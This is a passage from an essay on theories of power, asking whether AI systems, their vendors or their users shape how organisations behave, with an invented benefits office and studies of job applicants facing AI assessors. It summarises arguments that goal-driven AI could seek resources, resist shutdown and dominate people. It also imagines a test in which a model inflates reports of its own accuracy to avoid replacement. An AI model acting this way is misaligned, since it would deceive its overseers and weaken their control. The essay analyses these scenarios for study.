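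Dahl also required that A's action come before B's response and that the two be connected in some way, which causes trouble even when everyone involved is human. Nagel (1968), in *Some questions about the concept of power*, objected that requiring a positive action and a demonstrable connection excludes influence through anticipated reactions. In the Foreign Office case, for example, officials dropped a plan because they thought Parliament would hate it. Parliament had done nothing about that plan, so there was no action for M to compare with inaction. Nagel proposed modifying the economist John Harsanyi's extension of Dahl's concept to cover such cases directly.

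Samuel and Zelditch (1986), in *Expectations, Shared Awareness, and Power*, describe how Nagel's approach explains compliance with demands that nobody makes. B weighs each possible result of a choice by how much it matters to B and how likely it seems. B knows from experience what A prefers, so B can guess whether A would reward or punish a given choice. In their version of the rule, B complies when the expected reward for complying, plus the expected penalty for refusing, is greater than what B gives up by complying.

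Suppose the benefits manager values the open question on her form at 30 points. She thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that keeping it will lead to trouble that loses her 100 points. The expected loss is 40 points, so she drops the question. The calculation is the same whether the trouble would come from an angry councillor, misread claims or a leaking roof that ruins the paper forms. But how she estimates the 40 per cent depends on the source. For the councillor, she has to consider what he wants, and the risk would disappear if he came to like the open question. For the misread claims, she looks at last month's errors, and the risk remains until somebody repairs the software.

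Nagel's *The Descriptive Analysis of Power* (1975) builds this difference into its definition of power, which is an actual or potential causal relation between an actor's preferences about an outcome and the outcome itself. Baldwin's *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979) reports that Nagel found a causal definition attractive because it fits ordinary intuitions about power, makes circular claims less likely, and lets researchers use methods developed for studying causes in general.

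On this definition, A can have power without doing anything. The Liberal public's preferences in 1914 helped cause Grey's silence because he knew about them, so the public's silent influence counts as power. Rain has no power because it has no preferences, and the same is true of any AI system without preferences.

Hayward thinks that the constraints social arrangements place on people can count as power, and so would reject this definition. But the definition distinguishes Parliament from the rain and provides a reason for doing so, which Dahl's restriction of power to human beings does not.

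### Luck and decisiveness

If a sorting system has no power but keeps its place year after year, its position needs some other description. The political theorist Brian Barry supplied the vocabulary in an article called "Is it Better to be Powerful or Lucky?". Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, set out his terms before criticising the use that others made of them:

- Luck is the probability of getting what you want without trying.
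- Decisiveness is the increase in that probability if you try.
- Power grows with the range of opposition against which you would be decisive.

Luck in this sense doesn't have to involve chance. If Mexico's interests match those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico will get what it wants more often, which makes it luckier than Costa Rica but not more powerful.

Suppose a council has a 0.9 probability of renewing the contract for its sorting system, and nothing the system does changes this. The system's luck is 0.9 and its decisiveness is 0. Then a minister who dislikes such software takes office, and the probability falls to 0.2. The vendor lobbies the council and raises the probability to 0.6. The increase of 0.4 is the vendor's decisiveness, because the vendor tried to change the outcome, while the system's decisiveness remains 0 throughout.

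The vendor's 0.4 alone does not measure its power. An observer would also need to know how the vendor would do against other opponents, such as a hostile council or a claimants' group with good lawyers. A vendor that can win over one minister and nobody else is decisive in that one case but has little power.

A council will be keener to renew software that sorts claims well, so what the system does can affect renewal. But decisiveness measures the effect of trying, so good sorting would add to the system's decisiveness only if the system sorted well in order to stay in use. Similarly, a farmer is less likely to fell an apple tree that crops heavily, even though the tree isn't trying to survive.

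By Barry's definitions, strictly applied, the system has neither luck nor power. Luck is the probability of getting what you want, and a system that wants nothing cannot get what it wants. The 0.9 measures the luck of the vendor, which wants the income, and of the manager, who wants to avoid the upheaval of a replacement.

Dahl ran into a similar problem when he and two colleagues tried to rank American senators by influence. They had no record of what each senator had worked for before a vote, so they used his vote instead. A senator who never took a position and voted as he expected the majority to vote would have ranked near the top, because the Senate would nearly always have ended up on his side. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon. In Barry's terms, such a senator is often on the winning side but never decisive.

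### Whether the lucky can respond

Keith Dowding, a political scientist who uses rational choice theory to study power, applied Barry's idea to whole groups. Some groups regularly get what they want without acting, because of how their society is structured. Dowding calls this systematic luck. His main example is capitalists in a country with competing parties. Elections and short time horizons keep any government from moving to a socialist economy, so capitalists often don't need to intervene. Another example is property developers in a town where most residents also want growth.

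Dowding wanted to correct what he calls the "blame fallacy", the assumption that whenever some people are powerless, other people must be stopping them. He therefore defines social power narrowly, as an actor's ability to deliberately change other actors' incentives in order to bring about an outcome. In an interview with *New Philosopher*, he said that people sometimes call a group powerful because it gets so much, when it has few resources and is merely lucky.

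Dowding proposes telling power from systematic luck by looking at what happens when someone challenges a group's interests, since only a powerful group can respond.

Suppose the council in the invented case votes to go back to sorting claims by hand. The vendor can cut its price, promise a better version or threaten to enforce a penalty clause. The manager can warn councillors about the backlog. The software will keep sorting the claims it receives until somebody switches it off. The vendor and the manager have at least some power here because they can respond to the vote, but the software can't, so it fails the test.

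A defender of the dependence view might say that the software did respond when the office restored the open question, because it immediately began to misread claims. Lindblom's market punishes reform in much the same way, without anyone intending to punish. But Dowding's test is about responding to a challenge to one's interests. Investors who cancel a factory because of a new regulation are at least protecting their money, whereas misreading claims doesn't serve any interest of the software's. It may even shorten the software's time in use, since an office tired of misread claims may buy a different product.

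One of Dowding's own examples is harder to answer. In the interview he described a child who keeps refusing to give way to a bully until the bully loses interest, and he counted the child's stubbornness as a sort of power resource. The software may have the same resource, since no amount of pressure from the office will make it read free text any better. The likely answer is that the child could give in but doesn't, while the software has no more choice than a locked door.

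The test is hard to apply to anticipated reactions, because if everyone defers to a group in advance, nobody challenges it and there is no response to observe. In his account of capitalists, Dowding says that politicians may also avoid acting against business for fear that businessmen would intervene. That fear could be well founded even if no businessman had ever needed to act. An observer would then have to judge the group's capacity to respond from its resources, such as money, votes or reputation.

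In *Resources, Power and Systematic Luck*, Dowding (2003) defends this attention to resources against Barry's criticism and argues that his own definitions give empirical research a better foundation. By this standard, a system that returns only a category and a score has almost no resources to respond with. An AI system that could send messages and spend money on the office's behalf would have more. The test would then be whether it could use them to defend an interest of its own, or only to carry out somebody's instructions.

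### Whether lasting advantage can be luck

Lukes and Haglund think that "systematic luck" stretches the word "luck" too far. Someone whose interests match an outcome once, as when they win a lottery, may just be lucky. But chance alone can't plausibly explain a match that continues for decades, which in their view results from the continuing reproduction of unequal power. Chance may explain why a particular person was born into a position of advantage, but it doesn't explain why that position still exists.

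Dowding could answer that he never meant chance by "luck". He wrote that systematic luck is "closer to fortune or destiny" and comes from a group's place in the social structure. Lukes and Haglund reply that fortune and destiny don't explain anything either. They also object that the term takes politics out of the subject. Scandinavian countries with a social democratic history distribute income and provide welfare differently from other capitalist countries. Lukes and Haglund take this as evidence that political choices, not fate, determine how much power capitalists have.

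They also disagree with Dowding about the capitalists themselves. Like Lindblom, they hold that capitalists can constrain politicians simply by carrying on their ordinary business. Calling capitalists merely lucky leaves out this constraint.

Part of this dispute is about words, since both sides agree that capitalists often benefit without acting. But the choice of word affects research, because someone who attributes an advantage to luck may well not ask who set up the arrangement and who keeps it going, which someone who suspects power will ask.

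Lukes and Haglund then broaden the concept of power in ways that might seem to include AI systems. They share the view, familiar from Lukes's dialogue with Hayward, that power can be unintended and can lie in a failure to act, as when the United States declined to ratify the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. They add that power doesn't have to satisfy the wants of whoever holds it. A judge who sentences a defendant or decides who won an election exercises power through the rules of the office, and the judge's personal wants are supposed to be irrelevant.

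The judge is the most promising example for a defender of the dependence view. The office's rules turn the system's score into a decision about who waits, much as the law turns a judge's words into a sentence, and in both cases what the decider wants shouldn't matter. But a school with too many applicants may draw names from a drum, and although its rules make the draw just as binding, nobody thinks the drum has power over the children. Lukes and Haglund write that the powerful are both capable of affecting other people's interests and responsible for doing so. A judge can be responsible in that sense, because a judge can weigh a case and answer for the result, but the drum and the sorting system cannot.

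Even if the system had the kind of power a judge has, it would be power over claimants. The office could still change the rule that gives the score its force, just as a parliament can change the law a judge applies. Any influence the system has on the office would need a different explanation.

Their main argument against luck also depends on interests. They ask why some people's interests keep matching the outcome, and if a system has no interests, there is no match to explain. They allow that people can have objective interests they don't know about, such as an interest in something they would want if they were better informed. But their examples all concern beings who have desires, or who would have them if other people hadn't shaped their beliefs. A defender might claim that continued use is in a system's objective interest, but these examples don't support that. Something isn't in a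 system's interest just because it keeps the system going, since by that standard a bridge would have an interest in being repainted.

There is also a way for a technology to last without either luck or power. Lukes and Haglund themselves cite the economist Brian Arthur, who identified four mechanisms that keep a technology in place:

- High set-up costs make it wasteful to start again.
- People get better at using the technology the longer they have it.
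- It becomes more useful as other people adopt it.
- People who expect it to last make choices that help it to last.

All four could apply to the benefits office, and none of them requires the technology to have interests. The standard typewriter layout has stayed in use long after the typewriter for similar reasons, and nobody thinks of the layout as powerful.

The reply is much stronger when the lasting match is with people's interests. Lukes and Haglund cite John Gaventa's study of mine-owners and miners in the Appalachians, where open conflict gave way to control over the agenda and eventually to the miners' acquiescence. Something similar could have happened in the office. In the first year, caseworkers ask for written reasons and the manager overrules them. In the second, they expect to be overruled and don't ask, and by the fourth, new staff have never heard of the idea. A researcher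 who arrives in the fourth year finds a system whose limits nobody questions and may call it lucky. The files would show that the manager won a conflict and that her victory still has effects.

### Whether AI systems have preferences

All of this assumes that the system wants nothing. That is easy to accept for software that returns a category and a score, but less obvious for AI models that hold conversations, make plans and carry out long tasks. If any of these models have preferences, Nagel's definition no longer excludes them.

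Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, summarises an argument that some future systems will be goal-driven, meaning they will select actions because those actions promote some goal. Developers may build such systems on purpose, because machines that can be given goals are useful, or goals may emerge unplanned from training. Money and technology help with almost any goal, so many goal-driven systems would have a reason to acquire them. They would presumably also have a reason to stay in operation, because a system can't promote its goal once it is switched off.

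Bales doesn't consider this argument decisive, and he guesses that AI systems won't seek power insatiably. He also discusses an objection, based on the philosopher John Haugeland's work, that nothing can be goal-driven unless it "gives a damn", which would require having a body and a place in a social world. Bales thinks the objection should carry some weight but doubts that it's decisive, because future systems might meet the requirement and other ways of being goal-driven might be enough to cause concern.

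A fairly minimal preference might satisfy Nagel's definition, which requires something in the actor that favours one outcome over another and that would have led to a different result had it been different. A stable disposition could meet this requirement whether or not the system has feelings about the outcome. But the disposition would have to be the system's own, and stable enough to appear when the same question is asked in different ways.

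Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from their choices. Suppose a tester asks a model 100 times whether it would rather stay in service or have a better model replace it, and it chooses to stay 80 times. The tester then reverses the order of the options and repeats the test, and the model chooses to stay only 30 times. Most of the apparent preference came from the order. Allowing only two answers can also make indifference look like a preference, so the tester should let the model answer that it has none. Even a consistent answer would be weak evidence of a preference, because models learn from text written by people, most of whom want to go on living.

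To look for a revealed preference, the tester could have the model summarise its own test results, which will decide whether the office replaces it, and also summarise the same results presented as another product's. Suppose the model exaggerates the other product's accuracy in 5 per cent of summaries and its own in 25 per cent. Something is then biasing its summaries towards its own continued use. The tester would still have to rule out the vendor's instructions, since a model told to promote the vendor's products would produce the same gap, and the preference would then be the vendor's.

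Timaite and Castelle would reject this search for preferences inside the model. They argue that agency is something people attribute to one another, and sometimes to machines, in particular social settings, rather than a property that an individual has more or less of. They cite an experiment by Anicker and Flaßhoff in which some people regarded a chatbot as an agent after talking with it and others didn't. Timaite and Castelle add that talk of increasingly "agentic" models is convenient for companies that may want to avoid blame for what their products do.

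Their warning about blame is useful, but attribution is a poor basis for deciding who has power. Villagers who make offerings to a rain god are responding to the reaction they expect from a being with preferences. If attribution were enough, the weather would have power over this village but not over a neighboring one where nobody believes in the god. Bachrach and Baratz's idea of misanticipated reactions fits the case better. The villagers change what they do because of a false belief, and if anyone gains influence from it, the priests do. Office staff who avoid a step because they wrongly think a chatbot would resent it are in the same position as the villagers.

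Even good evidence that a model has preferences would not show that it has power over the office, because Nagel's definition also requires those preferences to cause the outcome. Imagine two models that misread free text equally badly. One consistently favours its own continued use, and the other is indifferent. If the office would switch to tick-boxes with either model, the first model's preference makes no difference to the form. An anticipated reaction in Nagel's sense would require staff to hold back because of what they thought the model wanted. For example, they might keep a plan to replace it out of the files it can read, in case it tried to prevent the change.

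### The capacity to control people and its exercise

In that last example, staff fear something the model may never do. Bales's paper separates the capacity to control people from actually controlling them. He starts from Dahl's idea of power over someone and calls such power "domination" when it is illegitimate. A basketball coach who sets the team's training with the players' consent has power over them but doesn't dominate them. Following the philosopher Philip Pettit, Bales allows that a party can dominate others merely by being able to control them, even if it never does.

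He then imagines many very capable AI systems that run crucial parts of the economy and the military, and use this position to gain wealth and political power. He thinks it is fairly clear that such systems would have the capacity to dominate people. He spends more of the paper on whether they would actively do so, because he thinks the answer is less clear.

An actor can influence others through anticipated reactions merely by having the capacity to act. The Liberal public never had to bring down Grey's cabinet, because Grey believed that it could. If the systems Bales imagines existed, governments might yield to them in the same way, and a researcher who looked only for acts of control would miss this influence.

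But Bales describes a capacity to control people if the systems "wished to", and he assumes throughout that they have goals. Without that assumption, it is hard to say what the capacity would be. A dam could flood the valley below it only in the sense that it might burst, and the sorting system could close the benefits office for a day only in the sense that it might break down. The manager has good reason to prepare for a breakdown, as people who live below a dam prepare for a flood, but she isn't deferring to anyone by doing so.

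The office may still have lost control of its own affairs. Bales mentions, but sets aside, the possibility that people will use AI in so many settings that the world becomes too complex for them to understand or shape. He counts this as a form of disempowerment, even though no AI system has seized anything. Dowding's warning about the blame fallacy allows for the same result, since people can lack power without anyone having taken it from them. For example, if a landslide blocks the only road into a town, the council can no longer decide when the buses run.

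## The case that the influence belongs to vendors and users

Unlike a landslide, the sorting system has an owner. A company decides what it costs, what customers may do with it and when to retire it. Other people also have a stake in whether the system stays. If an office that adjusts to an AI system is mostly adjusting to the company and these other people, then the influence belongs to them and not to the software they own, sell or want to keep.

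Several of the benefits manager's choices fit this description. She holds some claims over to the next month because the vendor charges more above a certain volume. She puts off adding a new type of claim because the vendor plans to retire the current version in March. She drops the idea of sorting by hand because the clerks, who now leave at five, and the claimants, who expect same-day approval, would complain. Each time, she considers people who could act differently and who care about the result. These are anticipated reactions in Friedrich's original sense, and they meet Nagel's definition of power because other people's preferences help cause what she does.

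The people behind an AI system's influence may work for a company that supplies the vendor. *AI Neutrality* (2026) points out that a product such as a chatbot consists of an application and the "foundation model" that powers it, and that the companies behind the most popular chatbots also rent their models to other businesses. The benefits office's vendor may therefore depend on a larger company. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, warn that these model providers compete with the startups that rent from them, and could use price, speed or quality of service to hold them back. A startup that foresees this might leave out a feature that its provider plans to sell. The benefits office would then find that its software can't write reasons for claimants, and would mistake the startup's caution about its provider for a technical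 limit.

### Systems as a means of power

The philosopher Seth Lazar's theory of power supports this view. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) applies the title phrase to automated systems that people use to exercise power over others by substantially determining what those others may know, what they may have and what their options will be. For Lazar, one person has power over another by being able to change the other's prospects, options, or beliefs and desires. Unlike Hayward, he reserves the word "power" for agents. He accepts that social structures often determine who has power over whom, but holds that agents ultimately exercise all of it.

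A car lease may come with software that disables the car when the driver misses a payment. The penalty used to depend on unreliable debt collection, and now it is nearly certain. The software has increased the bank's power over the driver, but that power still belongs to the bank. Lazar makes a similar point about COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. When the chief executive of the company that makes it prefers one definition of fairness to another, that choice affects thousands of cases in many jurisdictions. Previously, no individual could have had that effect without going through legislatures or courts.

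His most relevant example comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. Smartphone apps could help find people who had been near an infected person, and they seemed likely to work best when combined with manual contact tracing. But on most phones the apps could only work properly through a Bluetooth protocol developed by Google and Apple, and the two companies chose a decentralised design that protected privacy and could not support manual tracing. A health official who gave up on a combined system because "the phones can't do it" would have been right about the phones, but she would also have been deferring to a decision about privacy and public health that two companies had made for everyone.

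Lazar argues that if the people who design or deploy a system effectively control it, they hold the power and the system is their tool. By this test, an observer in the benefits office should trace each of the software's limits to someone who could have set it differently.

### Platform power

Users are another source of foreseen reactions. Culpepper and Thelen (2020), in *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, argue that politicians are reluctant to regulate certain large technology companies because so many voters rely on them. Politicians imagine the anger of voters who lose a cheap ride or next-day delivery. Culpepper and Thelen call this advantage "platform power" and write that it "happens in the minds of politicians", a phrase that could describe any anticipated reaction. It doesn't come mainly from lobbying or donations. It also doesn't come from the fear of lost investment that Lindblom describes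 in his account of markets, since Google and Facebook employ relatively few people and nobody expects them to stop promoting their platforms because of a new rule.

Platform power requires more than size. The public must both rely on a company's service and enjoy it. That rules out U.S. Steel, which people depended on but didn't love, and Lego, which they love but could manage without. Dependence without affection can even work against a company. Customers of an electricity monopoly side with the regulator because they want the state to keep prices down.

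Consumers also predictably stop protecting a company when an issue sets their interests against it or makes them think as citizens. In the United States, Uber presented itself as the champion of choice against inefficient taxi monopolies. When it faced new rules, it often added a button to its app that let riders complain to the city government. In Denmark, the taxi companies shifted the debate to tax evasion by Uber's drivers. The largest union commissioned comic videos about a "Poul Uberman", who keeps praising the service to colleagues and a mother-in-law who depend on the welfare state. The videos drew over 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people, and Uber lost the argument.

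Most of these cases are open fights, which are poor evidence of silent deference. Amazon's resistance to sales tax comes closer to the evidence Friedrich asked for. California passed a law to tax online sales, Amazon spent millions of dollars on a referendum campaign against it, and then called off the campaign when legislators agreed to delay collection for a year. The delay is a partial reversal, so by Friedrich's rule legislators probably took Amazon into account at other times too. But the campaign's slogan was "More Jobs Not Taxes", and the legislators may have worried about jobs, as Lindblom's officials do, rather than about irritated shoppers.

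The theory could also explain any result after the fact, by saying that voters were thinking as consumers if the company wins and as citizens if it loses. Culpepper and Thelen partly avoid this by predicting that a company that loses a great deal of consumer trust will suffer regulatory losses even if its market share holds up. Facebook's troubles after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal of 2018 fit the prediction, and California passed a sweeping privacy law soon afterwards. Culpepper and Thelen acknowledge, though, that platforms are too recent for a systematic test.

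When a mayor leaves Uber alone because he foresees how riders would react, the influence belongs to the riders by Friedrich's rule, yet Culpepper and Thelen credit the company. In Dowding's terms, a company that merely benefits from its customers' likely anger is systematically lucky rather than powerful. But Uber also had power of its own, because it could organise that anger through its app when somebody challenged it. Good Authority's *Uber wants to limit its drivers' rights in California*, an interview with Thelen, mentions that Google did something similar in Australia, where it used its services to lobby the public against a law that would make it pay for news.

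### How far AI services fit

Consumer chatbots easily meet the condition of scale. *The A.I. boom is following a familiar script*, an analysis by the consultancy Fideres, puts the combined share of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini at roughly 91 per cent of consumer usage in 2026, up from around 85 per cent in 2025. It is harder to show that users rely on any one of them, because people who can quickly switch to a rival have little reason to fight to keep the chatbot they use. In *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), an interview study of people who use AI companions, the less attached participants described switching platforms as a possible response to harm, especially if they could take their conversation history with them.

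Users with stronger attachments sometimes behave like Culpepper and Thelen's consumers. A petition called *Stop SB 243 & EU AI Act* opposes a Californian chatbot law and the European Union's AI law on the ground that governments should not decide which emotional connections are acceptable. Other users have acted as citizens, as in a 2026 boycott of ChatGPT over OpenAI's ties to President Trump and immigration enforcement, reported by the American news site Townhall. About 700,000 people had joined by the campaign's own count. Consumers do not reliably dislike regulation, either. In a 2020 Consumer Reports survey of 3,219 American adults, 60 per cent wanted more government regulation of online platforms.

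Politicians have noticed this mood. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* describes Florida's leaders as "channeling growing consumer anxieties about AI". In June 2026 the state became the first to file a civil lawsuit against OpenAI, and in September its attorney general, James Uthmeier, undeterred by the company's users, asked a court for a temporary injunction. Scribner's *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT* (2026) lists his requests: no new models without safety measures that a third party has approved, no minors on ChatGPT, and limits on its human-like features.

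Still, none of those requests would take the existing ChatGPT away from adults, and Scribner finds that states generally restrict how people use AI rather than trying to ban it. Uthmeier may have left adults' access alone because he foresaw their anger. He may just as well have asked for what he thought a court would grant, or never have wanted a ban. Only testimony from his office or drafts of the filing could settle which.

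Interested parties also influence which reactions politicians expect. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Wisconsin Bill Would Put Guardrails On Teen Use Of Humanlike AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a hearing on a bill to limit how chatbots interact with minors. Critics argued that its age checks would force some companies out of the state, the kind of loss Lindblom had in mind. A lobbyist for the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, added that the bill could cover a maths tutor that remembers a student's struggles, a loss parents would feel. Legislators who listened would have had reason to worry about companies leaving and parents objecting, whether or not either would have happened.

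Legislators use AI in their own work, which has no close parallel in Culpepper and Thelen's cases. The New Republic's *Tommy Tuberville Brags He Talks to ChatGPT* reports that members of the US Congress and their staff use chatbots to draft speeches, hearing questions and even amendments, and that the House bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot in one year. If these legislators considered restricting AI, they would have reason to expect losing tools they use, as well as angering voters. That expectation need not stop them from regulating. Senator Elizabeth Warren has used ChatGPT and wants stricter rules for technology companies.

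The argument fits the benefits office much less well. Claimants never see the sorting system and may not know it exists. They depend on it roughly as they depend on the electricity grid, and Culpepper and Thelen's reasoning suggests that such people would welcome regulation. Here the people attached to the system are the staff, thirty clerks who like leaving at five. They can make a manager's job difficult, but they are too few to decide an election.

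### Vendors that adjust to their customers

Vendors also anticipate how customers will react. The company that sells the sorting system wants the office to renew, so it may drop a planned price rise or keep an old version running for another year to avoid complaints. OpenAI restored GPT-4o after users protested in 2025. Under Friedrich's rule, this kind of reversal is evidence of anticipation, so OpenAI probably considers how users will react when it plans to retire other models.

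Governments sometimes ask for this openly. In a letter of 13 May 2026, two members of the House of Representatives asked seven AI chief executives how they would keep political bias and false voting information out of their products before the midterm elections. They wrote that the question was whether companies would "get ahead of the problem or be forced to address it" after the damage was done, according to MeriTalk's *House Members Press Big AI CEOs on Election Protection Steps*. A company that changed its model after reading the letter would be responding to a stated wish, but it would also be anticipating what Congress might do if the company refused.

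A product launch from the same year is harder to interpret. In August 2026, while several states were pressing for protections for minors, OpenAI released ChatGPT for Teens, a separate version for younger users. Scribner reports the launch alongside the states' demands but doesn't give OpenAI's reasons. The company may have hoped to prevent stricter rules. It may instead have been reacting to Florida's lawsuit, which it had faced since June, or it may simply have wanted the product. If the aim was to satisfy Florida, it failed, because in September Uthmeier still asked the court to keep minors off ChatGPT.

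Vendors can also give up more than anyone demands. The petitioners against the Californian and European laws claim that OpenAI withdrew older ChatGPT models in February 2026 because of those laws and went further than they required. If so, this would be a case of misanticipated reactions. But this is their interpretation of OpenAI's motives, and companies also retire models because they are old or expensive to run.

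A vendor will think hard about how a national government or a bank with 50,000 staff would respond to a change in its usage terms, but very little about how one benefits office would. Even large customers don't always get their way, as the US government's dispute with Anthropic shows. The small office is like Bachrach and Baratz's wheat farmer, whose effect on the market is real but tiny. The office has to plan around a product that the vendor designed with other people's reactions in mind.

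### Three comparisons that would tell the holders apart

An observer can separate the effects of the vendor's wishes, the users' attachment and the model's behaviour by changing one and holding the others as steady as possible.

An observer can test whether a supplier's terms caused a change by comparing offices that rent the same model from different suppliers. This is possible because some developers publish their models' numerical parameters, or "weights", so any company with suitable computers can run the models. Suppose ten offices rent one of these open-weight models from supplier A and ten similar offices rent it from supplier B. The observer should first give both versions the same few hundred forms, because suppliers may compress a model or add instructions that change how it behaves. If only A's customers hold claims over to the next month, the cause is probably A's prices. If all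 twenty offices replace the open question with tick-boxes, neither supplier's terms can easily explain it, but the original developer could still be responsible because it trained the model.

One test is to switch the office to a different model from the same vendor, keeping the price, contract and support staff the same. If the office restores its open question because the new model reads free text well, the old model's behaviour was the reason for the tick-boxes. If the tick-boxes stay, the reason may be the vendor's terms, but it may also be habit, or a weakness that both models share because the vendor trained them on similar data. Comparing offices that start fresh with each model would give clearer evidence than watching one office switch, because those offices have no old routines to keep.

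Comparing the same system with and without an attached public could show whether the influence belongs to users. Suppose one town lets claimants follow their claims through a chat window for two years, while in a neighbouring town only staff use the same software. Both councils then consider replacing it. If only the first hesitates, and its councillors mention the complaints they expect, the influence belongs to the users. If both hesitate equally, the public's attachment adds little. Culpepper and Thelen make a rough version of this comparison. They argue that mayors in several countries have regulated Airbnb more heavily than Uber because Uber's riders are often local voters, while Airbnb's guests come from elsewhere. But holiday lets also take homes off the market, so the two services differ in more than who uses them.

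The influence may well belong to different parties for different adjustments, even within a single office. Suppose an office lists 20 adjustments it has made to accommodate an open-weight model. It moves to another supplier of the same model and finds that 6 no longer serve any purpose. It then changes the model but keeps the new supplier, and 9 of the remaining 14 become pointless. Roughly speaking, 6 adjustments were responses to the first supplier's terms and 9 to the model's behaviour. The other 5 might reflect users, habit or faults common to both models.

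### Behaviour that nobody chose

Those 9 adjustments are the best evidence for people who attribute influence to the system itself. One might be a rule against handwritten letters, which was adopted because of a weakness nobody chose and stays in place after a change of supplier.

Lazar's view is compatible with this position. He thinks a computing system may itself exercise power if its behaviour comes from its own learning and it works at a speed and scale that put it beyond the effective control of the people who design and deploy it. Roughly, it must be able to affect someone substantially and to do otherwise, and it must not be under another agent's effective control. He says this doesn't require consciousness or moral agency, and he counts chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude as fairly clear cases of systems with power over their users. It is much more doubtful that a program that returns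 a category and a score could "do otherwise".

Defenders of the vendor's responsibility can answer that a company can be responsible for leaving a fault in place even if it never chose the fault. Until a customer reports the problem with handwriting, the company may have decided nothing. Once fifty customers have reported it and the company concludes that a repair would cost too much, the offices are subject to a decision, and Lukes would count that failure to act as power. This answer is much weaker when the company knows about a fault but cannot reliably remove it. *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (Perry, 2026) reports Uthmeier's claim that OpenAI has admitted it can't regulate its own technology. That is one side's account in a lawsuit, and even if it is accurate, OpenAI still decided to release the technology and could withdraw it.

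The office can pay someone to retrain an open-weight model on handwritten letters, which it couldn't do if only the vendor could alter the model. This gives the office some control, even though open-weight models seem to be the purest case of influence by a system, since the developer can't recall copies that other people already hold. If retraining would cost less than a year of extra clerks and the manager still keeps the rule against handwriting, the next claimant who can't fill in the form has a complaint against her.

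## Do people and organisations change their data and work to suit AI systems?

The office with a rule against handwriting is a made-up example, so it isn't evidence that anyone adjusts to AI systems in advance. Good evidence is hard to find because, as Friedrich saw, people who correctly foresee a reaction seldom leave a record of doing so. Researchers can test individuals by telling a randomly chosen group that an AI system will judge them and telling the rest that a human will, then comparing what the two groups do before anyone is judged. Any difference beyond chance must come from what people expect. Researchers can't easily run such experiments on ministries or companies, so the evidence about organisations comes from changes in their documents, data and code. These changes usually have several possible causes.

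### Job applicants who expect an AI assessor

Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, report 12 studies with 13,342 participants in all. They suspected that most people think AI values analytical ability over intuition and feeling, and that applicants who believe this would present themselves as more analytical.

In one experiment, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college that would assess how they approached a task. Those who expected an AI assessor averaged 6.00 on a seven-point scale of analytical thinking, and those who expected a human averaged 5.59. The gap is 0.44 standard deviations, which is moderate by the conventions of psychology. The same researchers repeated the experiment four times, with small variations and 1,424 more people, and found effects of 0.22 to 0.72 standard deviations. Replications by an outside team would be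 stronger evidence.

People have nothing at stake when they describe how they would approach an imaginary task, so Goergen and colleagues also asked 1,789 people to compete for places in a real research pool. Applicants ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, from most to least like themselves. The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to a score between 10 (all four at the top) and 26 (all four at the bottom), so a lower score means a more analytical self-description. The median was 16 among people who expected an algorithm to assess them and 18 among those who expected a person.

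People also polish their answers for human assessors, so another experiment included a group who described themselves without being assessed. They averaged 5.42 for analytical thinking, compared with 5.60 for people facing a human assessor and 5.85 for people facing an AI. The difference from the unassessed group was more than twice as large under AI assessment as under human assessment. If an employer had accepted only people above 6, 27 per cent of the participants would have got the job under AI assessment but not under human assessment. The researchers chose that cut-off as an illustration, but other cut-offs gave similar patterns.

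The most revealing experiments changed only what people believed about the algorithm. In one with 2,321 participants, some had to write down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong. They then ranked their analytical attributes about as high as people facing a human did. In another, with 2,370 participants, some read that it is wrong to think algorithms ignore emotion and intuition. They presented themselves as slightly less analytical than people facing a human did.

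So the applicants were adjusting to a belief about AI that one paragraph of text could reverse. Goergen and colleagues point out that this belief may be mistaken, because AI systems increasingly detect and interpret emotion. An applicant who hides her intuition from a system that would have rewarded it is complying with a preference that doesn't exist, which is a clear case of misanticipated reactions. In a sample representative of the United States by age, gender and ethnicity, the size of the adjustment did not differ reliably with AI literacy or familiarity with AI, although it was larger among younger people.

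Evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker. The team advertised two identical event-planning jobs on Upwork, a website for freelancers, and said that an AI would assess applications for one and a human would assess applications for the other. The 278 applicants rated themselves as more analytical when they were told an AI would assess them (an average of 4.41, against 4.02 for a human). But the researchers could only alternate their invitations between the two jobs, and freelancers chose whether to apply, so the jobs may have attracted different sorts of people. In a survey of 1,421 people who had taken a recruitment company's game-based test, those who suspected more strongly that an algorithm was assessing them reported adjusting their behaviour more. The correlation was 0.12, so suspicion accounted for only about 1.4 per cent of the variation in reported adjustment.

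Employers often promise that a human will make the final decision. When Goergen and colleagues tested that arrangement, people presented themselves as more analytical than they did under purely human assessment, though less so than under AI assessment alone. Claimants might therefore still write for the software even if a benefits office adds a caseworker at the end of its process.

Applicants who try to guess how such a system assesses them have little information to use. Shen and Gao (2026), in *When algorithms evaluate people*, note that candidates in an AI video interview cannot see the criteria, get no feedback and have no interviewer whose face might show how an answer was received. The benefits manager has much the same difficulty with her sorting system.

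People with so little information make different guesses. *Revealing the influence of AI and its interfaces* (2024) found that different AI interfaces could raise or lower both honest and deceptive attempts to impress in recorded video interviews. The University of Georgia's *Interviewing with AI?* describes research led by Lakhiwal in which interviewees embellished a great deal, hoping to hit on whatever the evaluator was looking for. The AI tool scored the embellishers as highly as candidates who honestly described the same qualifications, while human raters generally gave the embellishers lower scores. Explaining to candidates how the AI would evaluate them reduced the exaggeration.

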